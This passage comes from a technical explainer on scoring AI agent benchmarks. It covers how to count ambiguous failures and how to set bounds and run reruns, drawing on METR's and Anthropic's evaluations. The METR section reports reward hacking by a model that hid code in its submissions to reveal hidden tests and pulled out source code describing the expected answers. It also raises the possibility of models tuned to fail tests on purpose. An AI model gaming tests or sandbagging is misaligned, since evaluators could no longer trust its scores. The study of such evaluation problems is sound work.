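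The airline study supports this reply as long as people check the judge's flags. Without that check, a judge can introduce more errors than it corrects. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 92% of the faulty ones and 48% (12 of 25) of the sound ones. If a judge with those rates read all 400 recorded failures in the invented example of 1,000 runs, it would flag 92 of the 100 spurious failures and 144 of the 300 genuine ones.

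Only 39% of the judge's flags would be right, compared with 66% on the airline tasks, because spurious failures are rarer here. Counting every flagged run as a success would give a success rate of 83.6%, which is further from the invented example's true rate of 70% than the original 60% was. An evaluator can correct for such errors, but only after measuring them on a checked sample of the same dataset.

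### What the categories can separate

The airline rule determines only whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Developers usually want finer categories, since agents with similar scores can fail for different reasons. On 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were about the same.

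MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used set of failure categories. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design flaws, such as losing the conversation history; communication breakdowns, such as failing to ask for clarification; and poor checking of results, such as declaring success without evidence.

MAST classifies bad behaviour inside an agent system. It isn't designed to separate genuine failures from spurious ones, since none of its groups covers a wrong answer key or a crashed server. It can also leave unclear whether the model or the scaffold needs fixing. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating lost conversation history by adding another agent to summarise events, which changes the scaffold.

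*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, the control of its steps, or its actions. This helps a reader locate a failure in the transcript, but a mistake in reasoning can cause an action to fail many steps later.

*Model or Harness* (a harness is the same thing as a scaffold), a 2026 taxonomy with 41 failure modes, is better suited to ambiguous failures. Each mode is tied to a connection between two components, such as the model and its tools, and to the side of it that needs repair. A malformed tool call, for instance, might be the model's mistake or the result of a misleading tool description. The taxonomy also covers faults in the environment and the grader. METR's division into spurious, real and tradeoff failures concerns how to score a run, so an evaluator could use it alongside any of these schemes.

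The strongest of four model judges reached a kappa of 0.76 against human labels for the categories in *Model or Harness*. This suggests that the categories are clear enough for different readers to apply consistently. But agreement doesn't show that the labels identify the true causes, because a person and a model reading the same transcript can make the same mistake.

Judges also tend to do better with broad categories than with narrow ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that labelled whole debates sometimes identified the broad type of error but struggled to link it to a particular turn or to decide whether a later reply had repaired it.

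### When a failure has several causes

Most taxonomies allow several labels for each run, and readers often assign more than one. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 transcripts from ITBench, where agents diagnose faults in computer systems. They found an average of 2.6 failure modes per failed run for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. TRAIL, another collection of annotated transcripts, has 841 errors in 148 transcripts, according to *CatchBench* (2026).

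Many errors in a transcript do no lasting harm. Kimi K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful ITBench runs, which makes sense when an agent has to keep checking whether a service has recovered. Sebin and colleagues call some failure modes fatal because they are more common in failed runs, but this correlation doesn't show that the modes cause failure. They also list incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

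When a transcript contains several errors, researchers often choose one as the main cause. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers gave each of 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the outcome. They used secondary labels for later problems, such as testing the wrong thing or continuing to patch a broken workspace.

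Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the idea of a main cause a formal definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from correcting agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ and letting the later steps adjust. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

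If correcting any one of several mistakes would have made the run succeed, the earliest counts as the cause by convention. A developer might reasonably prefer to fix whichever is easiest.

### How well models find the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating the failures, or roughly 27 minutes on each. They were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion. In 2025 the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%.

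Results have improved since then but are still poor. *ReCast* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash as judges that read one step at a time. The judges found the right step in 30–32% of failures from automatically generated systems and 17–21% of failures from a hand-built one. *FALAT* (2026), a specialised search method, found the right step in 46.0% and 29.1% of failures in these two parts of Who&When. A stronger general model might do better than the three judges, at least two of which are small or economical.

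Naming the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than finding the step where it went wrong. On the hand-built system, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). A judge can therefore blame the right agent for the wrong reason, and agent-level accuracy alone would hide this.

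High scores on such benchmarks also need careful interpretation. To get failures with a known cause, researchers often insert an error into a run, as in Who&When Pro, a larger successor with 12,326 transcripts. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserting an error leaves traces. On one set of 311 text-game runs, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step 56–59% of the time. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step, without the rest of the run for context, found it every time.

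In those runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on the labels had learned to detect where the text stopped. They scored 99.7–100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

Natural failures give a fairer test, though there are fewer of them. On the AFTraj benchmark, a similar word-based classifier was right on 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the 55 natural failures. GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural failures. The natural failures came from a different mix of tasks, which may explain part of the classifier's drop.

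Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed τ-Bench runs to find the first database change after which the expected actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such a change. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed over to a human while success was still possible.

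The researchers label those runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end, so always choosing the last step matches their label 67–96% of the time. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranged from about 2% on retail tasks to nearly 40% on airline tasks. The airline figure may be unreliable, because the replay treats the benchmark's expected actions as correct, and Kirgis and colleagues found that many of them were wrong.

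### Changing the cause and rerunning

Whether a mistake was decisive depends on what would have happened if someone had corrected it. Zhang and colleagues' annotators estimated this by reading the transcript, as most judges do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the run at a saved point, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. Because a model's output varies, researchers usually need more than one continuation with the change and more than one without it.

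ChainSWE is a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the project to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents inherited the project as earlier work had left it. From this comparison, the researchers attributed 48% of the later failures to the inherited state, a share that would have been hard to estimate from transcripts alone.

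The same approach works for scaffolds. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) ran the same models with simple and complex scaffolds. Under the complex ones, 25 of 26 failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B were violations of the required output format. The models seemed to understand the tasks but kept adding explanations around their answers. Raising the time budget for the slower scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was a similar test.

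A rerun from a saved state is reliable only if that state is restored accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using tools that failed at random and a fixed script in place of a model. Without a fixed random seed, copies restored from the same state disagreed with one another in 17 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 22 when tools failed 20% of the time. With the same seed, the copies always agreed with one another but still differed from the original run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and 20 at the 20% rate. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference.

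Comparing the seeded copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault. The final grade happened to be the same in every case, so the experiment doesn't show how often imperfect restoration would change a conclusion about a real model.

Editing the transcript an agent sees also does less than undoing its mistake. If the agent has deleted a file, removing the deletion from the transcript doesn't bring the file back. The rerun then measures how the agent responds to a false record of events. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to restore the file as well.

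An evaluator who suspects a grading fault often needs to rerun only the grader. In the pylint task, someone could rewrite the tests to avoid importing `get_annotation` and run them on the stored patch. If the patch passes and the new tests check the diagram properly, the original failure was spurious. If the patch still fails, the import may have hidden a bad patch. In that case, the patch and the original test were each enough to cause a failure, so correcting only one of them would not have changed the label.

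## Whether to count, drop or rerun ambiguous failures

Some failures stay ambiguous even after people have read the transcripts, but the evaluator still has to publish a score. They can count these runs as failures, count them as successes, drop them from the calculation, repair the suspected fault and rerun them, or report the range of possible scores.

The invented example of 1,000 runs has 600 passes, 250 settled failures and 150 ambiguous ones. The table compares the success rate under each treatment with the true rate in two cases. In the first, 100 of the ambiguous failures are really successes, as before, so the true rate is 70%. In the second, only 15 are really successes, so the true rate is 61.5%.

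| Treatment (invented example) | Calculation | Score | Error if 100 are successes | Error if 15 are successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 600 / 1,000 | 60% | −10 points | −1.5 points |
| Count as successes | 750 / 1,000 | 75% | +5 points | +13.5 points |
| Drop | 600 / 850 | 70.6% | +0.6 points | +9.1 points |
| Repair and rerun | 150 new results replace the old | depends on the reruns | near zero if the repair works | near zero if the repair works |
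| Report a range | 600 / 1,000 to 750 / 1,000 | 60–75% | contains the truth | contains the truth |

### What dropping assumes

Dropping does very well in the first case, but only by luck. Let $a$ be the share of runs that are ambiguous, $q$ the true success rate among them, and $s$ the success rate among all other runs. The true rate is $(1-a)s + aq$. An evaluator who drops the ambiguous runs reports $s$, so the error is

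$$s - \big[(1-a)s + aq\big] = a(s-q).$$

The error is zero only if $q = s$, meaning the ambiguous runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. In the invented example, the reported score $s$ is 70.6% whatever the value of $q$, because the calculation ignores the ambiguous runs. If 100 of the 150 ambiguous runs would have succeeded, $q$ is 66.7% and the error is 0.6 points. If 15 would have succeeded, $q$ is 10% and the error is 9.1 points.

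If a power cut stops a random set of runs, $q$ and $s$ should be about equal. They are less likely to be equal if the evaluator looks for faults only among the failures, because the evaluator will then drop a failed run with a suspicious error message but keep a passing run with the same message. Dropping recorded failures can never lower a pass rate, and an evaluator who found a reason to drop all 400 failures in the invented example would report a pass rate of 100%.

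Dropping a run is sometimes harmless. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one of the institute's tests, in which models attack a simulated company network. It reports that both models solved the test "in every completed run". Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 because an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. GPT-6 Astra's score is 100% if the interrupted run is dropped and 92% if it counts as a failure.

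Either way, the model can clearly do the task. The small number of runs creates more uncertainty than the missing run does, since 11 successes in 11 runs only support a true success rate above about 76% (a one-sided 95% bound). A more serious problem, which Mathur also reports, is that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended. This made the successes easier, and no way of handling the failures can correct for it.

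### Worst-case bounds

The range in the last row of the table is a worst-case bound. If there are $n$ runs, of which $P$ are passes and $U$ are ambiguous, then

$$\frac{P}{n} \;\le\; \text{true success rate} \;\le\; \frac{P+U}{n}.$$

The lower end of the pass-rate range counts every ambiguous failure as genuine, and the upper end counts every one as spurious. The range requires no assumption about why the runs are ambiguous, so it is safer than dropping them, but the recorded passes and settled failures must be correct. If some passes came from memorised answers, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified, even the lower end may be too high.

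Running more tasks won't narrow a worst-case range if the same share of runs stays ambiguous. The range also leaves out sampling error, so it isn't a confidence interval. If the 1,000 runs in the invented example were independent, sampling error would add about three points at each end and widen the range to roughly 57–78%. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the real uncertainty would usually be larger.

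The range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds on at least 50% of the runs in the invented example. The model is over that threshold whatever the ambiguous runs turn out to be, and it would be under an 80% threshold either way.

A threshold of 65% falls inside the range. The model has 600 successes and needs 650, so it reaches the threshold if at least 50 of the 150 ambiguous failures are really successes. The evaluator therefore only has to find out whether the share of real successes among them is at least a third, and reviewers can estimate that share by checking a random sample.

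Ranges are less useful for comparing models. If one model's range is 60–75% and a second model's is 65–72%, the second could be anywhere from 10 points worse to 12 points better. These extremes are unlikely, because they require every ambiguous failure to be spurious for one model and genuine for the other. Ruling them out still requires an assumption or more evidence.

### Why a rerun can inflate the score

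Repairing and rerunning is the only treatment that produces new evidence. However, a rerun is a fresh attempt, and it doesn't recover what would have happened in the first one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing some task. If the evaluator reruns every failed attempt and keeps the second result, the expected score is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%.$$

The model hasn't improved. It has had a second chance whenever it failed and none of its passes were at risk.

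To avoid this, the evaluator can choose which runs to repeat based on a sign that doesn't depend on the grade, such as a crash before the agent's first action. If the task itself was faulty, they can rerun every attempt at it, including the passes. They also need to make sure the repair removes only the fault. Giving an agent more memory might prevent accidental crashes but also let the agent use methods that the original test ruled out.

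### Anthropic's experiment with crashed runs

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on the company's own cluster, with each task in a container (a sealed-off environment with its own memory and processing power). The scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and infrastructure errors ended as many as 6% of tasks.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed that amount but killed any container that went over it, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The provider behind the official leaderboard let containers go over it temporarily.

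Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs with strict limits, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap.

Tripling the resources removed almost two-thirds of the errors, but success didn't rise significantly (p = 0.40). According to Anthropic, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that wasn't going to work. If that's right, counting the crashes as failures was nearly correct, and dropping them would have overstated the score. Dropping 5.8% of runs as crashes would raise a hypothetical score of 60% to 63.7%.

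The statistics alone only weakly support this explanation. Success rose by about 6 points from the strictest setting to the uncapped one. Almost 4 of those points came after the threefold setting, so about 2 came from the step before it, in which errors fell by 3.7 points. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that about half of the runs that no longer hit errors succeeded.

A p-value of 0.40 for a 2-point gain implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, assuming a standard two-sided test. The true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. That range includes both zero and 3.7 points, the gain if every rescued run had succeeded. Anthropic's claim therefore depends mostly on what its engineers saw in the runs, and they don't give a count.

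Beyond the threefold setting, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The agents were using the added resources for approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites, which changed what the benchmark measured.

One Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, shows why a crash can be hard to classify. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

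The first kind of run ends in what looks like an infrastructure error, but the agent's choice of method helped cause it. The failure is genuine if the evaluation is meant to measure success on a small machine, but spurious if it is meant to measure ability with ample resources. Dropping all such crashes favours models that use resource-intensive tools, because it removes more of their failures from the results.

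The effect had the same direction in other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other developers. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents scored 1.54 points higher with five times the memory across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource amounts for each task: the amount guaranteed to the container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two limits are within noise of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic considers three times the recommended amount a reasonable upper limit. The noise comparison is unreliable with few runs, however, because even a large difference in scores can then be within noise.

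On some tasks, extra resources may never stop helping. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose performance kept rising with the logarithm of tokens used, across several orders of magnitude. For such tasks, the evaluator has to choose a budget and report the score as performance at that budget.

### The case for each treatment

Counting every ambiguous failure as a failure makes sense when the score describes a whole system. A customer who asks an agent to fix a bug gets no fix if the server crashes, whichever component was responsible. Counting every failure also leaves the evaluator no discretion, so two people with the same records get the same score and a vendor can't explain away its product's failures. Anthropic accepts that people sometimes want end-to-end tests of a whole system.

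The argument for counting crashes only works if the tested system resembles the one people will use. A crash on the evaluator's cluster is weak evidence about a product that runs on different machines. Crashes can also distort a comparison between two models if the cluster was less reliable when one of them ran. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers responded more slowly under heavy traffic, although they haven't measured this effect.

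An evaluator who wants to measure ability has good reason to remove outside causes of failure. A student whose exam paper is missing a page hasn't shown that they can't answer the questions on it. Fixing the problem and rerunning the task suits this purpose best. Dropping the run takes less work and can substitute for a rerun when the cause has nothing to do with the model or the task, as seems to have been the case with the interrupted run in the AI Security Institute's test.

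The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which causes of failure are outside the model. Memory limits, time limits and scaffolds are partly outside it, but coping with them can be a skill. The more causes an evaluator removes, the less the score reflects what users will experience.

When the score helps to decide whether a model is dangerous, it is safest to assume that the model has the ability being tested until there is evidence that it doesn't. If a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack fails a test because a server crashed, counting that failure as evidence of safety could lead to a release without adequate safeguards. A false alarm usually does less harm, for instance by causing a delay or unnecessary restrictions.

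Under this assumption, an evaluation in which every run crashed would score 100%, and a model would look more dangerous the worse the infrastructure was. Evaluators therefore need a way to reduce the number of ambiguous failures before they assume the worst about the rest.

### METR's guidelines for dangerous capabilities

METR proposed such a procedure in 2024, in the same guidelines that list spurious, real and tradeoff failures. The score is meant to reflect what a model could do with moderate extra effort, without the evaluator having to do all that work. METR had in mind theft of the model, users who try many clever prompts, and developers who might adjust a model so that it fails the test but keeps most of the underlying ability.

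The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning and a good scaffold, then uses a set of development tasks to improve both. The final score comes from a separate set of test tasks. When the model fails a test task, the evaluator handles the failure according to which of METR's three categories it belongs to.

The evaluator must correct spurious failures by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, working around the failure and letting the run continue from that point, or counting the run as a success. For example, if an agent stops to wait for a confirmation that would otherwise never come, the evaluator might supply one and let the agent continue.

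The evaluator makes no correction for "real" failures at this stage, but must already have made a good-faith effort to reduce them on the development tasks. For tradeoffs, the evaluator can either treat the failures as spurious, or work on at least the five most important types of failure during development and count whatever remains.

The guidelines also give criteria for deciding that a failure came from a model's habit rather than a lack of ability. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to notice and correct the mistake, and GPT-4 should be able to learn to recognise it accurately. The mistake should recur, mostly in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty probably has a fixable habit, whereas one that misjudges difficulty in both directions may lack a skill.

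METR forbids evaluators from using their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the score, a rule that follows from the purpose of the test. Dropping or rerunning recorded failures can't lower a simple pass rate, so if the rate falls, someone has probably dropped or rerun passes.

METR is stricter about discounting runs that passed for the wrong reason, because a developer who wants a model to look safe could dismiss many successes on those grounds. It advises changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug in the agent or task code, or if people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than the original human testers did.

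This asymmetry makes sense for a danger threshold but not for an advertised score. A developer advertising its model would benefit from correcting every spurious failure and leaving every spurious success in place, so the evaluator of an advertised score should investigate passes as carefully as failures.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet tested the three categories or run a full evaluation with this method. It based its central claim, that spurious failures are easy to fix and "real" ones aren't, on its staff's experience with earlier models.

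### What METR has done since

Later in 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities. A model that scores low might still do better with more work, which is the problem the guidelines were meant to address.

METR's current procedure still separates development tasks from test tasks. According to METR, its staff choose a scaffold and deal with spurious failures on a small development set, then run each test task six times. They often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Software and people flag possible cheating, and several reviewers check the flagged runs before anyone changes a score.

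Those changes can lower the score. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Reviewers confirmed 14, and rescoring those runs lowered the upper bound of the time horizon's confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. Rescoring is slightly at odds with the 2024 rule on discretion, though METR considered the cheating unambiguous and published the estimate without the change.

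METR also combined the two most generous treatments, counting the cheating runs as successes and removing the seven faulty tasks. This raised the time horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR had judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. Its conclusion therefore held under the least favourable scoring, so METR didn't need to settle which score was right.

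### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

This approach stopped working in June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

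A cheating run starts out with a pass label, but once the evaluator withdraws the pass, it raises the same problem as an ambiguous failure. The model didn't solve the task as intended, and nobody knows whether it could have done so honestly. METR scored these runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
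| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most generous estimate is at least 24 times the strictest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the most generous treatment only about doubled the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three GPT-5.6 Sol estimates a robust measure of its abilities, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks.

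Discarding the runs gave an estimate between the other two, but with a very wide interval. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Without the cheating runs, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the remaining tasks provided little information about where the curve should cross 50%.

Dropping these runs may also have biased the estimate. If the model cheated mainly on tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, its remaining runs would overstate its ability. If it cheated whenever it noticed a shortcut, including on tasks it could have solved honestly, counting the runs as failures would understate its ability. The three estimates don't show which of these happened.

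Reruns could help, because METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. An evaluator could close the loophole, state the rules more clearly and let the model try again. More long tasks would also help, since evaluators could then lose a few runs and still have data on tasks of that length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones.

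METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be right, but unlike the conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wasn't supported by the time horizon under every treatment. Some of the evidence METR used instead came from the company whose model it was assessing.

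### When to rerun, regrade or reuse

An evaluator who finds a fault after the runs have finished also has to decide which old results are still valid. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a rule for this in its version numbers, which have three parts, as in 4.0.0:

- A change in the first number means that evaluators must rerun the agents. It covers new tasks, corrected instructions, different tools or data, and new resource limits.
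- A change in the second number means that they can regrade the work they already have. It covers changes to the grader, such as loosening tests that are too strict or closing loopholes that let agents cheat.
- A change in the third number means that they can reuse the old results. It covers documentation, repairs to an unreliable reference solution, and fixing the version of outside software that would otherwise keep changing.

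A run stays valid after a change to the task as long as the change couldn't have affected what the agent did. If someone rewrites the hidden tests in the pylint task, the existing runs only need to be regraded. Adding the missing function name to the task description would require new runs, because agents would have information they lacked before.

The instructions and tests in Terminal-Bench's query-optimize task don't match. The maintainers could either change the tests and regrade the stored work, or change the instructions and rerun every agent. Regrading is easier, but agents that wrote for the language in the original tests would then fail through no fault of their own.

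Regrading also has limits when agents have cheated. If the maintainers close a loophole and regrade, the agents that used it will fail because their submissions didn't solve the task. But some of them might have solved it honestly if the loophole had been closed from the start, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability should rerun them.

Reusing earlier results after pinning a software version can also mislead. If the external software changed between two agents' earlier runs, those agents worked under different conditions. Pinning the version keeps later runs consistent but doesn't make the earlier ones comparable.

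Version 4.0 required a full rerun because the maintainers had changed the resource limits and the set of tasks. They followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, also ran these calibration experiments, so they aren't independent support for the method.

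Most of the errors that remain in version 4.0 are refusals and runs in which the model exceeded its limit on output tokens. More time or memory won't fix these. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it struggled to stay within its output limit. The maintainers think a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but they hadn't switched it on. Sonnet 5's failures at this limit could be due to wasteful token use, the setting, or both.

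The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had caused refusals, and two had become so easy that every current model solved them on all five attempts. Removing tasks that models refuse tends to raise scores, while removing tasks that every model solves lowers them. A model's score can therefore change between versions 3.0 and 4.0 even if it behaves the same way on every remaining task.

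### What to decide before seeing the results

In the invented example, the choice of treatment changes the score by up to 15 points, more than the gap between many competing models. Someone who chooses after seeing the results can usually find a defensible reason for the number they prefer. The developer can drop the ambiguous failures on the grounds that they aren't evidence about the model's ability and report 70.6%, while a competitor can argue that every failure should count and report 60%.

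The evaluator should first write down the target quantity, including the scaffold, the budget and the resource limits. If the limits aren't part of the target, they should run a small pilot with looser limits to see whether scores change.

Evaluators can then decide how to handle each cause of failure they expect. In an evaluation of ability, for example, they might rerun a task if the machine crashed before the agent's first action, regrade every model's stored answers if the answer key was wrong, and report refusals separately. Failures whose cause stays unknown would go into the range. Each rule needs an observable trigger, and evaluators should check for it in passing runs as well as failed ones, preferably without knowing which model produced them.

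Reruns need a limit, since an evaluator who keeps rerunning a task will eventually get a pass from any model with some chance of success. One replacement for each crashed run is usually enough. If the replacement crashes too, the run stays ambiguous, and the published record should include both attempts.

The evaluator should also choose one main score and say what they will do if the range includes a threshold that matters. When testing for a dangerous capability, they might act as if the model had reached the threshold until reviewers have checked more runs. When comparing two products, they might decline to rank the models.

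No list of failure causes will be complete, as the late discovery of CORE-Bench's grading errors showed. An evaluator who finds a new fault after the results are in can still correct it, as long as they apply the correction to every model and publish the old scores next to the new ones.

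## Correcting a success rate from a checked sample

An evaluator who wants one number rather than a range can have reviewers establish the true outcomes of some recorded failures, and then use what they find to correct the score. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example of 1,000 runs picks 100 of the 400 recorded failures at random, and the reviewers find that 25 of them are really successes. If a quarter of all 400 failures are spurious, the corrected success rate is

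$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 70\%.$$

The failures to be checked have to be chosen at random. Reviewers who start with the most suspicious ones will overestimate the share that are spurious, and if they start with the quickest to read, they may find hardly any. The correction also assumes the reviewers' verdicts are correct, but the two human teams that reviewed τ-Bench's 50 airline tasks disagreed on nine of them.

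### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The 1,000 runs are only a sample of what the model might do, and the 100 checked failures are only a sample of the 400. Let $r$ be the recorded pass rate, $g$ the spurious share of the failures, $n$ the number of runs and $m$ the number of failures checked. The corrected rate is $r + (1-r)g$. A small error in $r$ shifts it by $1-g$ times as much, and a small error in $g$ shifts it by $1-r$ times as much. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

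$$\text{SE}^2 \approx (1-g)^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\frac{g(1-g)}{m}.$$

In the invented example this is 0.000135 + 0.000300, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval of about 66–74%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second term, so checking more failures helps, up to a point:

| Failures checked (invented example) | Found spurious | Standard error | 95% interval |
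|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.0 points | 62.1–77.9% |
| 100 | 25 | 2.1 points | 65.9–74.1% |
| 200 | 50 | 1.7 points | 66.7–73.3% |
| 400 | 100 | 1.4 points | 67.2–72.8% |

The last row shows the ordinary sampling error for 1,000 runs with a success rate of 70%, which only more runs would reduce. If the evaluator wants the success rate only for these 1,000 runs, and not for similar runs, checking all 400 failures removes the uncertainty.

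An evaluator may need to check far fewer failures if reviewers have already confirmed that some are genuine. In the invented example, reviewers have confirmed 250, so the evaluator could sample only from the 150 ambiguous ones. Checking 30 of those would give a standard error of 1.9 points, slightly lower than the error from checking 100 of all 400 failures.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. A faulty test usually marks every correct attempt at its task as a failure, so 100 failures from ten tasks contain much less information than 100 failures from 100 tasks. One solution is to resample whole tasks when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, resamples papers in the same way. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing 82 whole papers with replacement.

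### How much agent scores vary between runs

Even with a perfect grader, the same agent's score varies between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified with three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

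Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same text until the 94th token, which was "search" in the first run and "check" in the second. The first run then looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

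A developer who wants to detect an improvement of $\delta$ points between two agents, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

full runs of the benchmark per agent, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With the median value of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, that means 9 runs to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. Many published comparisons use a single run.

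These numbers apply to comparisons on a fixed set of tasks. Generalising to other tasks adds uncertainty, because the choice of tasks also varies. For one combination that scored 34.4% on average, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, while the formula for 500 independent runs gives 2.1.

Run-to-run variation also affects what a single failure means. The same combination solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GLM-5.1 across five runs on each of 32 coding scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Even a genuine failure on one of those 16 can be poor evidence that the agent can't do the task.

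### Why checking only failures can mislead

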